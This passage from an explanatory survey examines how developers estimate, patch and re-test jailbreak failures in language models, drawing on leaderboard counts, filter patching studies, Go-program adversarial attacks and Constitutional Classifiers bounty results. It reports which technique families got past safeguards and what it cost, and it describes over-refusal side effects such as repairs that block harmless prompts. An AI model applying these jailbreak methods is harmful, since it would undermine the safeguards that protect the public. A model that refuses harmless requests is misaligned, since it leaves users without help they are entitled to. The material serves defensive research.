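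The estimate applies only to the version people tested. Suppose a crash at sign-in stops 30% of users, and a second crash would stop the same users just after sign-in. Testers report the first crash many times and never reach the second, so the formula correctly gives a low risk of meeting an unreported defect in the current version. Once the developer fixes the first crash, those 30% of users hit the second, which nobody has reported. A repaired product therefore needs new tests and a new estimate.

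### Comparing two testers' lists

A second method, *capture–recapture*, estimates how many kinds of failure exist. Ecologists use it to count animals, and software engineers have used it to estimate how many faults inspectors missed. Suppose tester A finds 40 kinds of failure, tester B finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. B found 12 of A's 40, or 30%. If B's chance of finding a failure doesn't depend on whether A found it, B's 30 should also be about 30% of all the kinds that exist, so the estimated total is

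$$\frac{40 \times 30}{12} = 100.$$

The testers have found 58 different kinds between them, which leaves about 42 unfound.

If both testers use the same tools and try the same ideas, their lists overlap more. With 24 kinds in common instead of 12, the estimated total falls to 50. The testers have found 46 kinds, so they appear to have missed only 4, but the larger overlap may only reflect searching in the same places. Testers who divide the work cause the opposite error, because a small overlap makes the estimate too high.

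The estimate can be far too low even when the testers never communicate. Suppose there are 100 kinds of failure, 40 easy to find and 60 hard. Each tester has a 70% chance of finding any easy one and a 5% chance of finding any hard one. On average, each finds 31 kinds, and about 20 are on both lists. The formula then gives a total of about 49, roughly half the true number. Models' failures probably vary this much in how hard they are to find, so an estimate from two lists is safer to read as a minimum.

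### What counts as one kind of failure

Both methods count kinds of failure, so their results depend on how testers divide the failures into kinds. Suppose 300 of 10,000 tests fail, each with a differently worded prompt. If every wording counts as its own kind, all 300 kinds appear once and the Good–Turing estimate is 3%. If testers group the failures by technique and find 60 techniques that were each used once, the estimate is 0.6%. If they sort all 300 into five broad categories that each occur many times, the estimate is zero.

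All three results can be correct, because they measure different things. The 3% is roughly the chance that the next test fails with some new wording, and the zero means that a failure outside the five categories seems unlikely. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies Good–Turing to deployed machine learning systems, describes a trade-off in which finer categories capture more of the differences that matter but contain fewer examples each. For a developer who plans to repair failures, the most useful categories would be patch regions, because the estimate would then give the chance that the next test reveals a failure that needs a new repair. Clusters based on wording or meaning may not match those regions.

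Tests can also come in clusters. Eriksson points out that butterflies of one species tend to live near each other, so it is more reasonable to treat each day of collecting as an independent sample than each butterfly. In the extreme case, all the animals live in a single cave, and an expedition finds either every species or none. If it finds none, no formula can predict what a later expedition will find.

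Automated testers often write many variations of a few starting prompts, which can make the usual estimate of how often new tests will find new kinds of failure too low. Suppose they write 100 variations of each of 100 starting prompts and find 20 kinds of failure, each in several variations of a different starting prompt. The usual estimate is based on the number of kinds found in only one test, so here it is zero. But all 20 kinds were found from only one starting prompt each, which suggests that testers would find about one new kind for every five new starting prompts.

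### The AI Security Leaderboard

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the nonprofit research group FAR.AI, is one of the largest recent counts of jailbreaks. The team collected 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced tester. The harmful requests involved chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.

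They counted a combination as a *universal jailbreak* if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in an area. To save money, they first tried each combination on 8 requests per area. If it worked on at least half of those, they tried it on 24 others, and they ran the full set only on combinations that passed again. The table shows how many combinations were universal in at least one area.

| Model | Random combinations (of 1,000) | Expert combinations (of 500) |
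|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

If the random sample is representative, 6.3% of the 100 million combinations, or about six million, are universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5. Many of these would differ only in minor ingredients, so their number is a poor estimate of how many separate weaknesses the model has.

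The leaderboard's cost estimates include a correction for this. Let $w_v$ be the probability that combination $v$ passes both a quick screen and a full test. Let $\rho_{uv}$ be the overlap between combinations $u$ and $v$, which is the number of techniques they share divided by the number that appear in either, ignoring any that every combination uses. Timm and colleagues compute two *effective sample sizes*:

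$$N_{\text{ind}} = \frac{\left(\sum_v w_v\right)^2}{\sum_v w_v^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_v w_v\right)^2}{\sum_{u,v} w_u w_v \rho_{uv}}.$$

The size $N_{\text{ind}}$ treats all successful combinations as distinct, while $N_{\text{eff}}$ discounts those that overlap. Their ratio, $N_{\text{ind}}/N_{\text{eff}}$, is the *redundancy factor*. For ten equally reliable jailbreaks that share no techniques, both sizes are 10 and the factor is 1. If all ten use identical techniques, $N_{\text{eff}}$ is 1 and the factor is 10. If every pair has an overlap of one half, $N_{\text{eff}}$ is about 1.8 and the factor is 5.5.

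The redundancy factor would directly measure how clustered the successful jailbreaks are, but Timm and colleagues don't publish its values. They report only the final costs, which combine the factor with other quantities such as the price per attempt.

Even the published values would need careful reading, because the effective number depends mostly on the average overlap between jailbreaks. If every pair has an overlap of 0.2, the effective number is 4.7 for 63 jailbreaks and 4.9 for 385, and it stays below 5 however many more testers find. It also describes the ingredients of the attacks, not the model's response to them, and jailbreaks with different ingredients can still share a cause.

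Other results suggest clustering. The expert's combinations relied on a few effective techniques, some of which raised success rates in both vulnerable models and across most areas. Random combinations also tended to succeed where the expert's did, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten pairings of these two models with an area. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited the same weak points more efficiently instead of finding new ones.

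This similarity would also make the two searches poorly suited to capture–recapture. Both drew on the same 67 techniques, so comparing their lists would give no information about jailbreaks that require other techniques.

The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also don't show that these models have no universal jailbreaks. When 1,000 random trials produce no successes, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (with 95% confidence). In a space of 100 million combinations, that would be up to about 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The automated scoring also missed about 24% of the successes that people identified in a check, nearly all of them on Grok and Gemini models. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% threshold.

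FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes the results as "a floor, not a clean bill of health". It estimates that finding a universal jailbreak for either model by this method would cost over $14,000, compared with $58 for Grok 4.5. Within days, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, an AI Frontiers article co-written by FAR.AI's chief executive, reported that someone had found a universal jailbreak that made GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyberattacks.

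### Failures too rare to sample

A failure that occurs once in a billion inputs will almost never appear in 10,000 random tests. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested ways to estimate the probability of such rare failures without having to observe one by chance. They used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random text. They counted it as a "failure" when the model chose a particular token as its next word. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind to learn the true probabilities, then picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was limited to about 65,000 runs.

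The more successful approach was *importance sampling*, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes failures common and then corrects for the change. Suppose 1% of inputs drawn this way fail, and each failing input is 10,000 times as likely as it was under the original distribution. Each failure then counts as 1/10,000, so the estimated failure rate is one in a million. Wu and Hilton tried two versions. One separately raised the probability of each token that made failure more likely, while the other accounted for interactions between tokens, using a search adapted from a method for finding jailbreaks.

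The other approach, *activation extrapolation*, works without finding a failing input. Its better version splits the model's final activations for each sample into two uncorrelated parts, then pairs every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the chosen token.

The table converts their average squared errors into a typical factor by which an estimate was too high or too low.

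| Method | One-layer model | Four-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 13 | 14 |
| Activation extrapolation | 7 | 9 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 4 | 7 |
| Importance sampling, tokens together | 6 | 5 |

The best methods were typically wrong by a factor of four or five when estimating probabilities that spanned a factor of 10,000. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's output using tokens whose true probabilities they knew. A developer who tests a large model for a rare failure has no known probabilities to calibrate against, so the errors would probably be larger.

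How well importance sampling works depends on whether failures are clustered. The new distribution has to include the failing inputs, and if it covers one cluster but misses another, the estimate will usually be too low. Wu and Hilton give the extreme example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, which is a random-looking code. Finding an input that produces a given code is infeasible, but the code's probability is easy to calculate by treating the output as random. A developer could then know the size of a scattered failure set without being able to find any of its members.

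The same idea can help estimate how often a single prompt produces a harmful answer when such answers are rare. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's activations to make an unsafe version, samples answers from that version and corrects the estimate for the change. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would usually include no harmful answers.

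### Forecasting the worst prompt

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used a small test to forecast what would happen with many more prompts. For each prompt, they measured the probability $p$ that the model gives a specified harmful output, even if it almost always refuses. They found that the highest value of $p$ tends to rise in a regular way as the number of prompts $n$ grows:

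$$-\ln(-\ln p_{\max}) \approx a + b\ln n.$$

They fitted this line to the ten riskiest prompts in a test and extended it to larger numbers.

For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a 1 in $10^6$ chance of producing the harmful output, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in $10^4$ chance. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in prompts, the riskiest of 10,000 prompts will have about a 1 in 460 chance, and the riskiest of 100,000 about a 1 in 60 chance.

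Jones and colleagues tested this on four versions of Claude with requests about 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have missed by a very large amount. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

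Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a key word. The typical error fell to about a factor of 1.5, and the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the riskiest prompt would work more than half the time.

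The forecast assumes that the riskiest prompts in a small test resemble the riskiest ones in a large deployment. This assumption can fail when a separate cluster of failures is too rare to appear in the test. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 belongs to a family that reliably jailbreaks the model. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of including none of them, in which case the fitted line doesn't account for the family. A deployment with 100,000 prompts has an 86% chance of including at least one.

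### Random users and deliberate attackers

All these estimates depend on the distribution of prompts that testers sampled, but an attacker chooses prompts that are likely to work. Suppose unfound failures make up 0.6% of ordinary use. If an attacker is at most ten times as likely as an ordinary user to try any given prompt, the attacker's chance of hitting an unfound failure is at most 6% per attempt. If the attacker is a thousand times as likely to try some prompts, the same calculation gives 600%, which puts no limit on the attacker's chance.

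In the leaderboard results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks about 26 times as often as random ones, although both came from the same 67 techniques. The expert didn't tailor their combinations to any particular model.

Wu and Hilton suggest estimating risk over a distribution that gives some probability to every input a model might receive, but the probabilities then become extremely small. There are $10^{500}$ possible prompts of a hundred tokens, so a single failing prompt could have a probability of only one in $10^{500}$ under random testing. The rarest outputs in their experiments had a probability of about one in $10^9$.

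Testers could instead search for failures as an attacker would. Jones and colleagues warn that this may turn up failures too rare to occur in ordinary use, and may still miss others if testers look in the wrong places. Their forecasts don't cover attackers who change their prompts in response to the model's answers. Timm and colleagues left such attacks out of the leaderboard because of their cost, although they expect them to be especially effective against the best-defended models.

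## When one patch removes a whole family of failures

A developer doesn't have to find every failure if each patch also removes failures that nobody has found yet. The amount of testing this saves depends on the size of the patch regions, which are the sets of failures that one patch removes together. Majumdar and Chavan calculated the saving for an idealised developer, and experiments with language models show how large patch regions are in practice.

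### The arithmetic of patch regions

In this model, every failure belongs to at least one of $m$ patch regions, and testing proceeds in rounds. While region $i$ contains any failures, each round finds one with probability at least $\eta_i$. The developer's patch then removes every failure in the region, and later updates never reintroduce them.

The chance that region $i$ is still open after $t$ rounds is therefore at most $(1-\eta_i)^t$. If $T$ is the number of rounds it takes to clear every region, then

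$$\Pr(T>t) \le \sum_{i=1}^{m}(1-\eta_i)^t \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}[T] \le \sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{1}{\eta_i}.$$

The second bound holds because the average wait for region $i$ is at most $1/\eta_i$, and clearing all the regions can't take longer than the sum of the waits.

Suppose a model has 10,000 equally likely failures, and each round of testing hits one of them at random. If each patch removes only the failure that prompted it, the last few take longest to find, as with the typos in the lookup table. Finding them all takes $N H_N$ rounds on average, where $N$ is 10,000 and $H_N = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1N$. If the failures fall into equal regions and each patch removes a whole region, the same formula applies with $N$ as the number of regions.

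| Failures removed by each patch | Patches needed | Average number of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 97,900 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 7,490 |
| 100 | 100 | 519 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 29 |

For 100 regions, the general bound gives 10,000 rounds, far more than 519, because it adds up the waits as if testers looked for one region at a time. The bound on $\Pr(T>t)$ is more useful here. It shows that 757 rounds are enough to clear all 100 regions with at least 95% probability.

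Adding one more region that testing finds only once in a million rounds raises the average time to clear everything from 519 rounds to about a million. A developer who stops after 1,000 rounds has almost certainly cleared the 100 common regions but has only a 0.1% chance of having found the rare one. The rare region may still contain a huge number of prompts, since $\eta_i$ measures how often testers reach a region, not its size.

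More of the same testing barely helps with such a region, but a different kind of testing can. Suppose the current testing finds the region once in a million rounds on average, and a specialist team would find it once in 1,000. If the developer gives that team one round in ten, the average wait falls from a million rounds to about 10,000.

Patches don't have to work every time. If each one clears its region with probability one half, clearing all 100 regions takes 1,037 rounds on average instead of 519. But every attempt must have some real chance of success. Retraining the word-counting model, as Zhang and colleagues did, had no chance of working, and more examples would not have changed that.

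The assumption that repairs last is hard to check. If a jailbreak works one time in ten, it will usually fail on a single retest even if the patch did nothing. It takes 29 failed attempts in a row to rule out a 10% success rate with 95% confidence. Majumdar and Chavan propose keeping a growing list of past attacks that every new version must block and harmless prompts that it must let through. Such a list guards against regressions on the prompts it contains, but showing that a whole family stays blocked needs a separate argument.

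The set of possible failures can also grow. A model that accepts longer conversations or new tools is open to attacks that were impossible before. Majumdar and Chavan prove that each attack is still eventually blocked if testing keeps a real chance of finding it, but there may never be a time when all attacks are blocked. For example, suppose new features create ten regions of failures a month, and the developer eventually fixes every region but takes two months on average. About 20 regions would then be unfixed at any time.

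### What one example can fix

The model takes patch regions as given. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of how large they are in practice. The researchers used six families of jailbreak and let the developer see one successful example from each. A language model then wrote 1,000 variants of each example with different harmful requests. The researchers trained a filter on these variants and on harmless prompts, to screen requests before they reach the main model.

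The filter cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on new attacks from the same six families, to about 0.4% of the original rate. On altered versions of the families, it cut the rate more than 15-fold, to about 6.4% of the original rate.

Most of this reach came from the generated variants. When the researchers trained the filter on the observed examples alone, attacks succeeded 12% of the time, averaged over both tests. With 1,000 variants per family, that fell to 1.3%. Filters that search for fixed text patterns also did well on the original families, cutting attack success more than 15-fold, but they lost much more of their effect on the altered versions. The same failures can therefore form one patch region for a trained filter and several for a list of text patterns.

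Each altered version kept its family's basic approach and changed only a detail, such as how it encoded the request or how many examples it put in the prompt. The filter had also been exposed to all six families. The test therefore shows that a patch can cover many variations on a known attack, but it doesn't show that patches for five families would stop a sixth.

Anthropic lists rapid response in the safeguards plan for its ASL-3 deployment standard. A developer can also respond to one failure with a broader repair than that failure requires. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes a universal jailbreak, found by government testers, that led the company to rework its safeguards instead of patching that one exploit.

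### Whether patches reach other families

Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, followed a filter that the security company Sangfor runs for its customers. From April to June 2026, the company patched the filter against a series of new threats. For each threat, an automated system started from at least 30 examples and wrote about 4,000 harmful and harmless training prompts. It then retrained the filter on a selection of these prompts and everything selected in earlier rounds.

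The researchers published results for six of the threats. Three were new ways of disguising a request, and three were harmful subjects the filter had never learned. The table shows the filter's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the filter misses harmful prompts or blocks harmless ones.

| Threat, in the order patched | Before any patch | Just before its own patch | After its own patch |
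|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese rewriting | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| Territorial misinformation | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Physical-harm misinformation | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Mathematical notation | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

Patches for other threats helped only a little. Five of them raised the score for mathematical notation by about 11 points, and the patch for mathematical notation itself added another 28. For the five later threats, earlier patches accounted for between 4% and 27% of the total improvement.

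The patches generalized further within a family. The researchers reproduced versions of the three disguises from published attacks and never used them in training. The final filter scored between 92 and 97 on these versions. The patches also lasted. In later rounds, no score for the first five threats fell more than 1.5 points below its level just after that threat was patched.

The table probably understates how much a patch for one family also protects against others. A threat was listed only if it got past the version of the filter then in use, so a family that an earlier patch had completely blocked would never have appeared.

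The system closed 14 of the 15 threats that came up in those months. It failed twice to fix the other, an attack in a language with little training data, and handed it to human staff. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) tested the same kind of weakness in large chatbots. In 2023, researchers had found that attacks in such languages got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time. By late 2025, GPT-5.1 was still 14.6 percentage points less safe in Hausa than in English, but Claude 4.5 Opus was safer in Hausa. The paper hypothesizes that developers had used the earlier findings in training. Even if they did, removing the gap didn't make Claude safe, since it scored only 44.6% in Hausa and 37.1% in English.

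Some defences do work against families of attack that were not in their training data. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) adjusts a few of a model's attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens. After training on plain harmful requests without any jailbreaks, it rejected 96.4% of attacks on average. Adding two families of jailbreak to the training data raised that only to 96.6%. A detector in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) caught 99.98% of attacks from families left out of its training, but all these attacks had the same narrow aim of making a model reveal its hidden instructions.

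Tests of separate guard models, which screen prompts or answers for another model, are less encouraging. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one guard let through 3% of attempts by one automated attack and 19% by another. The second attack typically tried only 24 prompts per request, compared with 720 for the first. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the guard that scored highest on public test prompts, at 91.0%, scored only 33.8% on 145 prompts written for the study. The new prompts may have been harder, or the public ones may have been in the guard's training data.

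The results may differ because the defences learn to detect different things. A defence that detects harmful requests can block them in any disguise, but one that detects a particular disguise stops working when the disguise changes. This would explain why training on plain requests was enough for *AttentionSwitch*, although none of these studies tests this directly.

### Whether new attacks are combinations of old ones

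If new jailbreaks mostly reuse old techniques, a developer could prepare for them in advance. Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, using 32 jailbreak papers published between November 2022 and November 2024. An automated pipeline extracted 16,901 "skills" from the attacks, such as presenting a request as academic research, and condensed them into a dictionary of about 397 basic skills, called primitives.

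The dictionary is *sparse*, meaning that it describes each skill as a weighted combination of only a few primitives. The researchers built it from attacks that appeared before 15 August 2024 and tested it by describing the skills in later ones. Those skills needed about five to seven primitives each on average. The descriptions improved as the researchers added more attacks to the dictionary, then levelled off. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* presents this as a sign that new attacks contain less and less that is new.

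This is weaker evidence of predictability than it sounds, because the pipeline picks the right primitives only after it is given the attack. There are about 80 billion ways to choose five primitives from 397, so the dictionary alone isn't enough to predict a new attack. The levelling off could also mean that the dictionary will always miss some part of new attacks, however many old attacks are used to build it.

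The newest attacks also appeared only about three months after the cutoff, in November 2024, when many researchers would have been working on similar ideas. A useful control would be to describe harmless prompts with the same dictionary. If the dictionary fit them equally well, the primitives would be general ways of writing a prompt, and we would learn little about jailbreaks from the good fit.

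As a more direct test than describing attacks, Dabas and colleagues trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Zephyr 7B, to resist prompts they had generated by combining several primitives. The models became more resistant to attacks that were not in the training, including some spread over several turns of conversation, without refusing many more harmless requests. One of them resisted most families of attack better than OpenAI's o4-mini, a commercial reasoning model.

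These results show that developers can build some of the protection in advance. Covering more skills in training helped more than extra data alone. But examples of single skills were not enough against more complex attacks, so the developer also had to train on combinations. Patching each skill separately therefore wouldn't necessarily stop attacks that combine them.

It's also unclear whether skills that people can describe are the right units for a repair. In a follow-up, *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026) recorded a small Mistral model's activations on 1,494 jailbreak prompts from 32 papers. The jailbreak families differed as text, but their activations overlapped heavily when plotted in two dimensions. Such a plot can make separate groups appear to overlap, though, and it took 25 dimensions to capture 73% of the variation.

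They then used the activations to choose training prompts that lay as far apart as possible. They compared this with choosing at random by counting how often the trained model refused 2,000 new attacks from a public collection.

| Training examples | Refusals, spread-out choice | Refusals, random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 141 | 125 |
| 80 | 437 | 402 |
| 90 | 452 | 437 |
| 100 | 498 | 461 |

Choosing examples by their activations reduced the number needed by roughly a tenth, since 80 chosen examples did as well as 90 random ones. The number of examples mattered much more than how they were chosen. Even with 100 examples, the model clearly refused only a quarter of the attacks, so the set was far from having one example for each region that a patch would fix.

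### What a patch breaks

The size of a patch region means little without a measure of what else the patch changes, because a filter that blocks everything also removes every jailbreak. For *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) collected 400 prompts that had led open models to give harmful help, 50 for each of eight models. For each prompt, they generated 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases, translations and misspellings, and ten harmless prompts, five with the same structure as the original and five with the same key words.

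The variants give some direct evidence of clustering. Before any repair, the four models in the main experiment refused only about a third of the variants. So most of these failures seem to have neighbours that differ only in wording, although a model that doesn't refuse may still give a useless answer.

The researchers then tested four repairs that push a model's activations towards refusal, using internal features like those Arditi and colleagues found. The table gives averages over the four models. The last column shows the percentage-point change on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

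| Repair | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless neighbours answered | Change on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4% | 98.4% | – |
| CAST | 72.5% | 80.3% | −1.3 |
| AlphaSteer | 79.8% | 89.7% | −7.0 |
| AdaSteer | 85.3% | 83.1% | −6.0 |
| AST | 90.2% | 51.5% | −16.5 |

AST, which pushes every prompt towards refusal, blocked more harmful prompts than the other three repairs but also made the models refuse nearly half of the harmless neighbours. The other three, which adjust the push to each prompt, caused fewer of these mistaken refusals. All four repairs affected prompts well beyond the exact failures, including harmless ones.

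A test of general ability can miss this damage. On Llama 3.1 8B, CAST lowered the MMLU score by only 0.07 points, but the share of harmless neighbours that the model answered fell from 97.1% to 70.8%.

The pattern also varied between models, so side effects measured on one model are a poor guide to those on another. On Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model, AST blocked fewer harmful prompts than AlphaSteer (62.5% against 79.7%), but the model still answered more of the harmless neighbours (94.5% against 74.8%).

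*PatchBench* measures damage around one failure at a time, but the researchers fitted each repair to a large pool of prompts, so the losses come from a broad repair rather than a patch for that failure alone. A patch for a single failure might do less damage, but the developer would need many of them, and Canesse and colleagues leave open how the losses from many repairs add up.

Repairs that respond to a jailbreak's disguise are especially likely to block harmless prompts. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) found that jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.1% to 18.7%, averaged over the systems it tested. It warns that developers may respond by training systems to refuse anything that looks like a known jailbreak. Such a system would score well on the benchmark even if it couldn't tell a harmful request from a harmless one in the same disguise. MLCommons may therefore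 measure the two kinds of refusal separately in future.

Careful training can avoid much of this. Before its role-play patch, Sangfor's filter caught 97% of harmful role-play prompts, but it also blocked 67% of harmless ones. Ming and colleagues included harmless role-play in the training data, some of it deliberately similar to harmful role-play. The patched filter caught just as many harmful prompts and blocked only 1.7% of the harmless ones.

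## What happens when patching meets a persistent opponent

The patches to Sangfor's filter worked against threats the company had already seen. An opponent who studies the patched system and searches for a new way to defeat it is a harder test. The clearest version of this test comes from the board game Go, where every attack ends in a win or a loss and researchers can retrain both the attacker and the defender.

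### Superhuman Go programs and circular groups

In Go, two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program when the attacks began, learned by playing against itself. Before each move, it searches possible continuations. Researchers measure this search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions it examines per move.

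Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. Their first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early and end the game while behind on points. The researchers then added a hand-written rule that stops KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. With this rule, KataGo played about as well as before, and the next attacker won no games this way.

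That next attacker found a different weakness. KataGo misjudges groups of its own stones that form a ring, and doesn't respond to the danger until it is too late to save them. The attacker won 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, which makes it much stronger than the best human players, and 72% when it used ten million. Yet the attacker played poorly enough to lose to human amateurs. Several other superhuman programs had the same weakness, and human experts learned to exploit it without a computer's help.

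### Three defences

After the attack came to light in 2022, KataGo's developer had the program play a small share of its training games from hand-written positions with circular groups, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that this training produced a program that never lost to the original attacker. But attackers that continued training against the patched versions found other circular groups that worked.

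| KataGo version | Attacker's win rate | KataGo's visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the new training | 95.7% | 4,096 |
| May 2023 | 47% | 4,096 |
| December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
| May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |

The December 2023 version had more than twice as much training on circular groups as the May 2023 version, yet it lost more often, because the attacker had improved too. The May 2024 version had also trained on positions from the attacks that beat its predecessor, and it still lost more than half its games with 16 times as much search.

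The December 2023 version had another weakness, unrelated to circular groups. A separate attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits by getting KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. This attack worked less well when KataGo searched more.

Tseng and colleagues then tested whether repeated patching would eventually leave no attacks that worked. For nine rounds, they trained an attacker against the current version of KataGo, then trained KataGo against that attacker. Each new version soon won more than 95% of its games against the latest attacker and could still beat the earlier ones. But a ninth attacker, trained against the final version, won 42% of games even at 65,536 visits. Another attacker, not used in the nine rounds, won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

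Their third defence changed the network's design. KataGo's convolutional network processes small neighbourhoods first, so it might handle large rings poorly. The researchers trained a new program with a vision transformer, which lets distant parts of the board influence each other directly. A retrained attacker beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The original attacker, which had never trained against this program, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that only plays itself may rarely meet an opponent who exploits rings.

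### Why one description did not mean one repair

The phrase "circular groups" describes nearly all of these attacks, and a novice can easily learn to defend against them. By most of the tests in earlier sections, this is a coherent failure mode, and it even transfers between programs. Yet KataGo learned to handle some circular groups but not the rest.

The attackers varied the size and position of the ring and the stones inside it. According to Tseng and colleagues, these differences hardly matter to a human defender, but what KataGo learned from one variation didn't carry over smoothly to the next. What people describe as one failure mode therefore contained many patch regions. Unlike the word-counting model, KataGo could learn from its patches, but it learned individual variations rather than the general idea. The rule against early passing avoided this problem because it didn't depend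 on what the network had learned.

Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that a Go program might become fully robust by training against a large enough collection of attacks, if researchers can find attacks with less computation. They also report that the ninth attacker took only 26% as much computation as the final version of KataGo. This doesn't show that attacking takes less computation than patching, because KataGo's total includes learning to play Go in the first place.

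Failed attacks were a poor sign of safety. Three of the nine attackers did relatively badly against the version they had trained to beat, which a developer could have taken as proof that the patches were working. The ninth attacker later beat all three of those versions, even when they searched heavily. The researchers concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training.

### Constitutional Classifiers

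Developers of language models also face opponents who keep searching for jailbreaks, and Anthropic has published unusually detailed results on one defence. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters based on a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model uses the list to write training examples for the filters, including some disguised with known jailbreak techniques. One filter screens each prompt, and another checks the answer as the protected model writes it and can cut it off partway.

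Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, spending more than 3,000 hours in total by the researchers' estimate. A successful jailbreak had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. None of the 113 reports met this standard, although nine included answers to more than six of the questions. Many of the best reports relied more on weaknesses in the automatic grading than in the filters.

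The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which would make it useless as a product. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In automated tests it blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. But the human testers had attacked only the prototype, so the two headline results, thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak and few unnecessary refusals, came from different systems.

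In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) had testers attack a version of the earlier design that had a low refusal rate. This time, the testers found four universal jailbreaks, after an average of 27 hours' work each.

The researchers then changed the design in stages. The new classifier judges each answer together with its prompt, because some answers look harmless on their own. To save computation, the final system first applies a simple probe to the guarded model's activations and sends only about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. In the table, a jailbreak is high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Computation is shown relative to the earlier design.

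| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Prompt and answer judged together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| The same in two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Testers found one universal jailbreak for the second system after 100 hours. Testers in the bounty programme did not find any for the two-stage system, but experts working outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak.

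The reduction in computation is large and clear, but the evidence that the final system is harder to break is weaker. If it were no harder to break than the earlier design, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none and about a 32% chance of finding no universal jailbreak. Together, the three newer systems had eight high-risk jailbreaks in nearly a million attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the earlier design. That is stronger evidence of progress, although the test questions and rewards also changed between systems.

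### Safeguards broken and repaired

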